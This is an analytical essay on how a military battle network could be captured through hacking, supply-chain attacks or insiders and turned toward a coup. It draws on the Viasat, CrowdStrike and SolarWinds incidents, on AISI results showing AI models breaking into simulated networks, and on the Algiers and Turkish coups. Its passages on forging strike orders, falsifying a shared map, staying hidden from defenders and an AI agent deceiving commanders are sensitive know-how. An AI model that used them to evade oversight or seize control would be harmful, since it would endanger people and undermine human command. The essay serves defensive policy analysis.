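On 24 February 2022, as Russian forces invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). They reached the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Most modems went offline within about 45 minutes.

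Having many modems gave no protection, because they all took commands from the same management system. The satellite was unharmed, and Viasat's government and mobile customers kept their service. Viasat managed those customers' service directly, whereas a subsidiary of the French firm Eutelsat ran the consumer section that the intruders attacked. In Germany, about 6,000 wind turbines lost their remote connections but kept turning.

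The hackers denied service by taking over the system that managed the modems. The modems obeyed genuine commands from that system, and a Viasat official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hackers had used its "normal function". Soon after the attack, two cyber specialists writing for the Modern War Institute guessed that a corrupted update was to blame and used the case to warn that JADC2 could become a single point of failure. Their warning is still reasonable, but Viasat found no evidence that anyone had used the update process, so better checks on updates would not have stopped this attack.

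Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, said in March 2022 that the Viasat hack had caused a "really huge loss in communications". Many people took him to mean that the army could not coordinate its forces. He later explained, in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, that the army relied mainly on land lines, which had kept working, and that it had lost a backup. Critics objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once the Russians jammed their radios. The Carnegie Endowment considers some effect on front-line units plausible but unconfirmed, while EuRepoC (2023), a European research group that tracks cyberattacks, judges the effect on military and police communications to have been limited. On balance, Ukraine's redundancy seems to have worked. The land lines survived because they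 did not depend on Viasat's management system.

### One update that crashed and one that didn't

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and regularly receives new rules for spotting attacks. On 19 July 2024, new rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never had to read it. The new rules required the software to read it, which sent it past the end of the list. A separate program had checked the rules before release, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 pieces of information.

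The House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024) records a CrowdStrike executive's admission that the company sent the rules to all customers "in one session". The machines that crashed made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Still, Delta Air Lines reportedly cancelled more than 5,500 flights (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update*, 2024). The outage also affected several federal agencies, including the agency that helps the others with cybersecurity.

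In the CrowdStrike outage of July 19th, an organisation could lose both its main computer and its backup if both were online and ran the same software. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* notes that Linux and Mac computers kept working. Windows machines that were switched off while CrowdStrike was distributing the file were also unaffected. The outage was accidental, and it disabled computers without giving anyone control of them.

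CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group, watches for trouble and then releases them to wider groups. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. These measures work well against faults that quickly become obvious, but they may miss code that a spy hides in an update, because the spy will try to make sure that nothing crashes.

Russia's foreign intelligence service had already done this to the software company SolarWinds. Federal agencies widely used its Orion software to monitor and manage their networks, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The Russians broke into the company's systems, tested their method with trial code and, from February 2020, hid a back door in files that SolarWinds then sent out as Orion updates. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) reports that nearly 18,000 customers received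 a compromised update, and that the spies then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets. These included nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). The security firm FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the Russians began hiding the code.

The victims shared a supplier and its update channel. Orion kept working, so its users saw no failure. A staged release would probably not have exposed the back door, and a spare server running Orion would have given the spies another way in.

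In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders took control mainly to read information, but in some networks they could have gone further. Microsoft describes how they used administrators' rights to obtain the certificate with which an organisation signs its login tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. They could then forge a token for any existing user, and on a battle network those users would include officers who can approve strikes. GAO gives espionage as the intruders' main purpose, so the forged tokens are better evidence of what such an intruder can do than of what these intruders did.

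### Drones over the Gulf

Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two of the three zones that Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). AWS said that water used to fight the fires caused further damage (Fortune, 2026).

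According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the simultaneous strikes defeated recovery plans that relied on several zones. The zones were in separate buildings, but the same enemy could reach all of them. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took that whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. It said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its redundancy could withstand (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

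*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers who kept everything in the damaged centres had nothing to restore. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The attack was a simple case of denial, because they could destroy the servers but gained no access to the data on them.

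Storing copies of data far apart is the right protection against drones, but it does little against someone trying to take control of the system, because a customer with copies in Bahrain and Europe will often manage both from one account. Anyone who takes over that account can read or alter the data in both places.

### Updates, logins and clouds in a battle network

If every edge node in a division installs the same release on the same night, a fault in that release can stop them all, however far apart they are. The Army could reduce this risk by updating one brigade first and leaving some headquarters on the previous version for a week or two. But McNamara and colleagues recommended frequent releases for their speed, and staggering them would give up some of it. In war, a brigade may suffer casualties while it waits for the update.

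A second organisation could catch a back door like the one in Orion by building each release from the source code on its own computers and comparing the result with the supplier's version. To go unnoticed, spies would have to tamper with both builds in the same way. This check works only if the supplier hands over its source code, and it would miss a back door that one of the supplier's own engineers had written into that code.

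The attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network suggests that maintenance commands need guarding too. A battle network must be able to reset or reconfigure many devices remotely, because handling thousands of them in person is impractical. Limiting how many devices one account could reset in an hour would probably have reduced the damage to KA-SAT considerably. Requiring a second administrator to approve large resets would also help, if that person used a separate account system.

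Identity services are harder to protect because so much else relies on them. A National Security Agency advisory warns that an attacker who compromises any component that authenticates users, assigns privileges or signs login tokens can abuse the trust placed in the whole system. Five backup sites would keep a military directory running after a missile strike, but if all five trusted the same signing key, a thief with that key could log in through any of them. Storing the keys securely therefore matters more for DISA's planned identity system than the number of backup sites.

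For strike orders, the Army could require a second signature made with a key that the main directory neither issues nor stores. A cheaper check would be for the firing unit to call headquarters back on a land line. Calling back is slow and wouldn't work for a missile defence battery with seconds to act. But someone who had captured the directory would not automatically control the telephone, so the call could expose a false order even if every screen looked normal.

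Cloud hosting raises the same issue on a larger scale. DefenseScoop reports that budget documents describe Maven as a cloud-based application. The planned mix of large data centres and movable servers should help it survive missile attacks. The movable servers may also help against capture, because troops can disconnect one from a headquarters they no longer trust. They would need to be able to administer the server themselves and feed it data directly from their own sensors. Otherwise they would have only the data the captor last sent them. A disconnected server also won't receive the update when headquarters cancels a spy's account.

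Jamming complicates any rule that requires more than one approval. If a unit can't reach a second approver, it may be unable to fire when it urgently needs to, so commanders will want an emergency mode in which one approval is enough. A captor with one stolen key could then jam the links to trigger that mode. The Army could limit the damage by restricting what a single approval permits, such as by allowing a unit to shoot back at an attacker but not to strike a new target fifty miles away.

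### Would more suppliers help?

Forethought recommends that armed forces use systems from several independent AI projects to develop military AI, so that one project's secret loyalty can't spread through the whole force. It also warns of common-mode failure. If one company's AI were much better at designing weapons, it might design most of them and reuse the same software, so a few flaws could leave most of the weapons open to attack. Maven relied on a single company's language model until 2026, which makes this kind of concentration easy to imagine.

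The main objection is that every supplier adds engineers, passwords and computers through which someone might get in. The Modern War Institute article warns that each new device and user adds vulnerabilities, but it also argues that separate systems may be safer because access to one does not give access to all.

Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how an armed force arranges its suppliers. Suppose again that each supplier has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised. With one supplier for the whole force, a captor has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything. If three suppliers work on the same network and each can reach all of it, his chance rises to about 3 per cent. If each supplier serves a separate third of the force, he has about a 3 per cent chance of capturing at least one third, but only a one-in-a-million chance of capturing it all. If any two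 of the three suppliers' systems have to agree on every order, his chance of getting everything is about 0.03 per cent.

Splitting the force may offer less protection than it seems to. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. One third of an army could be more than enough for a coup of this kind. The other two thirds would still have working networks to organise a response, which is a real advantage, but only if their commanders chose to act.

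At present, the Pentagon's supplier diversity is mostly in applications. Outside companies will write applications for Maven, as in the Army's NGC2, and the budget documents include money to pay them. These applications add possible entry points but no independent check, although strict permissions can stop an application from reaching much beyond its own job.

A second data layer might be affordable. Doubling the Army's fiscal 2026 request for the NGC2 data layer would have added only about 4 per cent to the NGC2 total. The larger costs would come from training people on two systems, testing every application twice and maintaining software to translate between the systems.

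Independence is also difficult to check. The airlines, banks and government agencies whose computers failed together in July 2024 were separate organisations that used the same security product. Two defence suppliers might share a cloud host, a code library or the AI model that writes their software. Even independent suppliers are little help if everyone prefers the same one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has several AI advisers to choose from, but most personnel use the most capable. Coup plotters hack that one and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup already has the army's support.

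Money for a second supplier is probably best spent on the last check before a weapon acts. A different company could write a small program that checks each order against the program's own record of who may order what, using keys that the main supplier doesn't hold. It would be much cheaper than a second network and short enough for inspectors to read line by line. Commanders may still dislike it because, besides stopping false orders, it could stop a genuine one by mistake.

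## Could an outsider seize the network by hacking?

Outsiders have no office, account or contract to abuse, so they have to break in. Hackers who automate much of the work with AI could probably get into parts of an American battle network. To command forces through it, they would also have to keep control without being noticed, and there is no public case of anyone doing that to an army.

### Many weapons, one flaw

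In Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group might gain an army by hacking. In their scenario, the group uses AI that is far better at hacking than anything its opponents have to break into many autonomous weapons at once, disabling some and taking control of the rest. With a large enough lead, the group could find separate flaws in many kinds of weapon, though a few flaws might be enough if most of the weapons shared software.

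The hacker in their example is an insider, a president who has restricted the best hacking tools to himself and a few officials. When the legislature opposes him, he uses them to hack his own army's robots and imposes martial law. A foreign intelligence service would face the same technical task with less knowledge of the target, and few people would accept its authority afterwards.

The researchers conceded in 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for this, and that still seems true in December 2026. Maven's orders go to units with people in them, and in July the 4th Infantry Division had not yet connected its new drones to NGC2.

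The plot also depends on a large lead in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A group is therefore unlikely to keep such abilities to itself for years. But a coup can be over in days, so a four-month lead might be enough if the armed forces' defenders also lacked the better model.

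### What official testers found

The Pentagon employs hackers to test its systems by attacking them. In January 2015 the head of its test office, Michael Gilmore, reported that determined attackers could probably get a foothold in most of the department's networks and might then be able to degrade important missions.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018) reports that in these tests, between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system.

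Operators often failed to notice the testers' attacks. In one test they did not suspect an attack when the testers crashed the system, because it often crashed anyway. In another, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so operators could not tell from it that anything had changed. Some programme officials dismissed results as unrealistic, although the testers had used fairly simple tools. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

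These tests are old, and GAO did not name the weapons, so they are better evidence about practices in weapons programmes than about Maven or Lattice. The Army's 2025 memo on the first NGC2 prototype showed that newer software can have similar problems. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. That leaves fewer people to oversee testing of software that suppliers may now update every few weeks.

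### Twelve attempts, twelve break-ins

AI has made break-ins much cheaper and faster since GAO's review. AISI measures this with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

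AISI then built harder ranges and published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. The table combines these results with earlier ones from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Network simulated | Model | Successful runs |
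|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
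| Zero Energy | Hardened company | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI deliberately left a way into The Last Ones for models to find, but not into Zero Energy. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

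AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login credentials but effectively began in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

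The model succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which suggests that its true success rate there is at least about 78 per cent. If the rate were lower, the model would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in 20. But every run was on the same network, so the results are weak evidence of what share of other hardened networks the model could break into.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular classed as easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top class, "elite". The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the classes are only a rough guide to difficulty. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 17 per cent of the hard challenges.

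How fast models improve matters as much as any single score. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded the projections.

These results make it much easier to imagine hackers attacking many systems at once, which is one part of Forethought's scenario. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost roughly $168,000, less than many armed forces pay for one missile. The hackers would still need a way into each network.

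### What a military network adds

Zero Energy differs most from a military network in having no human defenders. AISI had the same reservation in April, when it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, partly because the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy added stronger automatic controls, which did not stop the newer models, but it still had nobody to see an alert, disconnect a computer and investigate. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden.

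Classification is another obstacle, because someone who breaks into the Pentagon's unclassified network still has to pass a guarded gateway to reach the secret targeting map. Units near the fighting are often out of contact, so an intruder may lose access to them just when he needs it. Weapons also run specialised software, which is probably less familiar to AI models than office software. However, the later Mythos version succeeded three times on the industrial range, which suggests that unfamiliar equipment slows models down but doesn't stop them.

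Separation from the internet has failed to keep intruders out of military networks before. In 2008 malicious software from an infected flash drive spread through both classified and unclassified American military networks. A foreign intelligence service had put the code on the drive. Two years later, in *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, called it the most significant breach of American military computers up to that time. Data could flow from what Lynn called a "digital beachhead" to servers under foreign control, which is the first degree of capture.

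Other features of AISI's test apply more easily to military networks. Headquarters run a lot of commercial software, which has the same flaws whether a company or an army uses it. Nobody planted the flaws in Zero Energy, and experts had reviewed the design. A real attacker could also get the foothold that the models were accidentally given, through a recruited soldier or a stolen account. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

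Real networks have more ways in than Zero Energy, which was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users to make mistakes, but they are also harder to navigate. AISI described its result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities. However, AISI has not tested a classified network with alert defenders, so the result sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on what the models could do against one.

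### Finding the flaws first

The same abilities help defenders. An army can use a model to find flaws in its own software and repair them before an enemy attacks. Forethought recommends doing this for governments, AI companies and essential infrastructure before powerful hacking models become widely available, with several people monitoring how the models are used.

Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

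Software companies have used AI to find and fix flaws, and Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that it was enabling people to do so faster than ever. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

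Three weeks later the agency was less reassuring. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using cheap open models and hacking software written for security testing. One such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so ordinary good security practice would still have helped the victims.

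Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, an attacker whose AI crashes a headquarters server by mistake loses a little time, but soldiers may die if the defenders' AI mistakenly shuts down the targeting map during a battle. Commanders will therefore want a person to approve what the defenders' AI does.

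Armed forces may also benefit less than companies from faster software fixes. Apple can send a fix to millions of phones in a day, but an army has to check that the fix doesn't break a weapon and then get it to vehicles that may be out of contact. If this takes longer than the four to seven months before open models catch up, a restricted release will not have given the army enough time. An army could shorten the wait by testing fixes for its most widely shared software first.

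Safeguards on public models give some extra protection. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These measures don't bind a government with its own model, anyone who has stolen one, or senior staff at an AI company who can use a version without safeguards. Restricted release also leaves AI companies to decide who can use the models to attack networks or prepare for attacks.

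### An hour of disruption or months of control

Hackers can disrupt a network quickly and don't need to hide afterwards. Most of Viasat's modems went down within an hour, and the outage was obvious. Once victims notice an attack, they can disconnect machines, replace passwords and keys, and communicate by telephone. An intruder who wants to command forces has to prevent this response or finish before it takes effect.

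An outsider can seize the network by staying hidden, but his odds get worse with time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the defenders of each system search independently and have a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering him. He has about a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden in one system for 90 days. If he needs ten separately guarded systems, his chance of staying hidden in all of them for that long falls to about one in 8,500. He would therefore do better to break in shortly before he acts, and AI helps by cutting the time a break-in takes.

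If all ten systems share the same software, one flaw may let the intruder into all of them in a night. But once one set of defenders finds him, the others know what to look for. An army that shares warnings quickly regains some of the security it lost by using the same software everywhere, unless the intruder has also taken over the system that carries the warnings.

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium plant at Natanz, discovered in 2010, shows that hidden control of physical equipment is possible. The code damaged centrifuges on a network with no internet connection while operators saw normal readings. Its makers, widely believed to be American and Israeli agencies, had designed it to perform a few fixed actions on one plant's machines. Commanding troops is different because orders have to fit a situation that changes by the hour, and the people who receive them ask questions and report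 back. An AI agent inside the network might answer convincingly for a while, but each exchange would give someone another chance to notice the deception.

Brief disruption could still decide a coup if the plotters already had some soldiers on their side. They would only have to keep the rest of the army confused or out of contact, rather than command it, until they held the capital. An outside hacker is therefore more dangerous working with people inside the armed forces than alone, because he can disrupt the units that might oppose them but needs them to supply the troops.

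## What could someone in control of the software make armed forces do?

Someone who controls a battle network's software can put targets on the map and send orders that look genuine. The effect depends on who or what receives them. Some drones will carry out a task as soon as it arrives, but a howitzer needs a crew to load and fire it. Taking over a country requires far more people, who have to keep cooperating for weeks.

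### One false order, from screen to gun

Suppose someone in control of the software wants an artillery battery to shell his own country's parliament. He can carry out the early steps of the kill chain alone. He adds a fake enemy headquarters to the map at the parliament's coordinates, attaches forged drone video and keeps renewing the record so it looks like a live target.

An officer normally has to approve the strike in the target step. Someone in control of the software can enter that approval from a stolen account, though the account's owner or the legal staff might notice. The software can then recommend which battery should fire and send it the order.

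From here on he needs people. Soldiers at a fire direction centre receive the order and pass it to the guns. Others have to fetch shells, which peacetime armies usually keep in guarded stores, and then load, aim and fire. The gun crews know roughly where they are and which way their guns are pointing. An air strike needs mechanics, armourers and a pilot who can recognise the city below.

The same people would be much easier to deceive about targets abroad. A crew launching a missile at coordinates in a foreign country usually can't check what is there. Someone in control of the software could therefore probably cause a massacre abroad, or even start a war, well before they could turn an army on its own capital.

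At home, the captor would do better with an order that seems lawful. If he marked the president's aircraft as an enemy bomber, an air defence crew with a minute to decide might shoot it down, believing they were protecting the president. The crew would be applying their rules correctly to false information, so their loyalty would not stop them. But he could not easily use the same trick to make them occupy a ministry the next morning.

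Someone in control of the software can also falsify the last step, assessment, without help. He might delay the response of units elsewhere by deleting a strike from the map or blaming it on a foreign enemy, but people near the explosion could still report it by phone.

### Weapons that take tasks directly

An uncrewed weapon removes several of the people who might object to an order. A Lattice task can go straight from the operator's screen to a drone. Somebody still has to charge the drone, arm it and put it where it can take off, but after that a false task can launch it before they know about it.

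The captor's force is then limited to the weapons that are ready. With 200 armed, single-use drones he could make at most 200 attacks, and he would need soldiers to prepare more drones. The soldiers maintaining the drones could also disconnect the batteries once they saw what was happening. Still, 200 attacks in one evening could kill most of a government's leaders, which would be a catastrophe even if the captor never went on to govern.

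The number of weapons that accept strike tasks this way isn't public, and Maven's strike orders apparently still go to units with people in them.

### Why holding a capital takes people

The Institute for the Study of War (2016) reported that on the night of 15 July 2016, officers trying to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used Turkish air force planes to strike the parliament, the presidential palace and the headquarters of the intelligence service. The strikes did not give them control of any of the three, and by morning the coup had failed.

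To hold a building, plotters have to keep armed people there. Guarding 50 sites with ten soldiers at a time, in three shifts, would take 1,500 soldiers, or perhaps two or three battalions, not counting those needed to patrol streets or detain ministers. Coups have succeeded with roughly this many soldiers, but only where the rest of the army did not intervene.

Governing takes still more cooperation. *15 Temmuz Darbe Girişimi Başarılı Olsaydı!*, an article in Kriter, a Turkish magazine fiercely hostile to the plotters, describes the martial law directive they sent out that night. The plotters dismissed every provincial governor, placed the police under martial law commanders and announced a curfew from six in the morning. They also named officers, who would keep their military posts, to run the central bank, the state banks, the national telephone company, the state news agency and the civil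 service of every ministry. The plotters could send out these orders in one message, but to carry them out they needed thousands of policemen, clerks and bankers to come to work and take instructions from officers they had never met.

In *Coup d'État*, the best-known handbook on coups, Edward Luttwak describes a coup as a form of politics that requires guns "as an aid to persuasion", and says coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much. Someone who captured the software and could only launch weapons with it would have very little of the persuasion a coup needs.

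### Joining the side that looks like winning

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain how coup plotters win over officers who have not yet chosen a side. He compiled a dataset of all known military coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, used interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana, and studied the failed Soviet coup of 1991. By his count, 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67 per cent in Latin America and half in Asia had at least one attempt in that period, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

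Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", and rejects the idea that it is a small battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. Officers he interviewed did not want to start a civil war or get their soldiers killed for a lost cause, so they tried to work out which side the rest of the army would support. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact".

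An officer who much prefers the government may still help to overthrow it if he is sufficiently convinced that everyone else will. In an example with invented numbers, a colonel values winning on the government's side at 10, winning on the plotters' side at 4, and losing on either side at 0. If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, joining it is worth 4*p* to him and resisting is worth 10(1 − *p*). He does better by joining once *p* is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent.

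Two patterns in Singh's data fit this theory. Coup attempts led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by middling or junior ones, and a general can more easily make a coup look settled. Success in a country's past coups also correlates with success in later ones. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, retells one of Singh's examples in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others are on board.

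The statistics are weaker support than the case studies. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that they rest on only those two correlations, and that generals may succeed more often simply because they command more troops. The statistics also have a selection problem. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that plotters act only when their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so success rates mostly measure how much risk they will accept. If he is right, generals may do better partly because they have more to lose and wait for a better moment.

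Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss the role of beliefs and civilians. Singh's sample leaves out coups before 1950, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from one country. In Tokyo in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and in the first hours their sympathisers among the generals had the upper hand. Then the emperor, whom the officers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the rebellion down, and nobody important could go on supporting it. Information clearly matters in a coup, but people's existing beliefs affect which information will sway them.

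### A false map and a telephone

Singh's theory suggests that the common operating picture would be valuable to capture. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, he distinguished a television broadcast, which creates common knowledge, from Twitter, which spreads information privately. When a general speaks on television, each officer knows that the others heard him too. A shared military map has the same property. If a colonel sees on it that most of the army has joined the plotters, he will assume that every other colonel sees the same thing.

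Each commander knows what his own brigade is doing, so he could notice if the map showed it incorrectly. With software that shows different data to different users, the captor could give every commander a map that was right about his own unit and wrong about the others. The captor could also hide a column of tanks with loyal crews.

A few telephone calls might expose a false map. Suppose an army has ten brigades, and one brigade commander's map falsely shows that six of the other nine have joined the coup. If he telephones one of the nine at random and gets an honest answer, he has a two-thirds chance of learning that the map is wrong. With two such calls, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. The calls have to go over a system that whoever captured the software doesn't control, and the commander needs a reason to make them.

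Shared communications can also make a coup harder to hide. If a brigade leaves its barracks without orders, thousands of users may see it move, and loyal commanders can find one another quickly. This is a threat to plotters who have not captured the software. Even if they had captured it, people could still see troops from their windows and contact one another by private phone or radio.

### Algiers, April 1961

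In April 1961 a group of retired French generals led by Maurice Challe seized power in Algiers, hoping to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French Algeria. Force Publique's *Alger ne répond plus* (2023) contains the recollections of a gendarme who tried to find out which regiments had joined the coup. He was in effect building a common operating picture by hand when he messaged all the gendarmerie companies and agreed a colour code with them, red for the rebels and blue for units loyal to Paris.

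By his account, all the Foreign Legion and parachute units were red. In other units the officers were divided, but the troops, largely conscripts, were openly hostile to the coup. Even those in the mountains had transistor radios.

On 23 April de Gaulle appeared in uniform and forbade all French people, above all soldiers, to carry out the rebels' orders. *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* reports that Radio Monte-Carlo, which listeners could pick up in Algeria, repeated the speech every hour. Conscripts heard it and blocked officers who were tempted to join the rebels. The rebel generals had also appealed directly to the conscripts, promising shorter service, but failed to win them over. By 26 April the coup had collapsed.

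The broadcast had much of the effect Singh would expect. A conscript who disobeyed his captain on his own risked prison, but after the broadcast he knew that thousands of others had heard the same order and had the same excuse. However, the gendarme recalls that the conscripts resented being stuck in Algeria, so they had their own reasons to side with de Gaulle. An hourly speech asking them to stay for another five years might have had much less effect.

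The soldiers owned the transistor radios, and the signal reached them without passing through their officers. A modern soldier who gets all his news of the operation from a tablet controlled by headquarters would be easier to isolate. Most soldiers at home also carry private phones, but an army in the field may confiscate them because an enemy can track them.

### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish plotters went further than the generals in Algiers by using the army's own message system, MEDAS. They captured the chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, at headquarters in Ankara. Brigadier General Mehmet Partigöç then sent directives to units through MEDAS. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *The moment the coup attempt started to foil*, he distributed a list of new appointments at 21:28, instructions on which units were to do what at 21:53, and a declaration of martial law at 22:21 (Kriter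 puts the declaration at 22:15).

This was an attempt at the fourth degree of capture, issuing orders that others obey, and it partly worked. General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in Istanbul, told a parliamentary inquiry that parts of five units in the city had joined (TBMM's official record, *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2016). But the plotters already had followers in the armed forces, so it's hard to tell how many soldiers moved because of a MEDAS message and how many would have moved anyway.

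Partigöç made procedural mistakes in the messages. He used the highest level of urgency, which he had no authority to use after working hours, and he signed for the chairman of a "Council of Peace at Home" without giving a name or rank. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Dündar was the first commander to notice that something was wrong with the messages.

Phone calls play a larger part in Dündar's own account. At about 21:40 Istanbul's police chief rang to ask about soldiers behaving strangely. Dündar set off for the Bosphorus bridge in civilian clothes and called four superiors on the way, including Akar, but none answered. Soldiers at the bridge fired into the air when he approached. Later he telephoned his two corps commanders outside Istanbul, and one told him a "fake order" had arrived. Both said they would not carry it out. Dündar had an interest in stressing his officers' loyalty, but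 his account is first-hand and specific.

The loyal commanders then coordinated as well. Dündar said on television that a small group was behind the coup, and the governor's office gave broadcasters the telephone numbers of other senior commanders so they could go on air too. One unit set out for Istanbul from Lüleburgaz, but the authorities blocked it at the motorway toll booths. Dündar had a loyal armoured brigade ready outside the city but decided against bringing it in, because the crowds might not have been able to tell its tanks from the rebels'. A trustworthy shared map would not have solved that problem, since the crowds couldn't have seen it.

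A high-ranking source told Hürriyet Daily News that without the formal mistakes, the messages might have deceived many units, at least at first. That seems right, and it is the best evidence from Turkey for the case for alarm. Someone who controlled the whole message system could have sent them from Akar's account, with his signature and the correct level of urgency. But Kriter reports that drafts of the directive named Akar as the council's chairman, and that the plotters left him out because he refused. Even if they had used software to forge his signature, they would still have lacked his help in persuading the other commanders.

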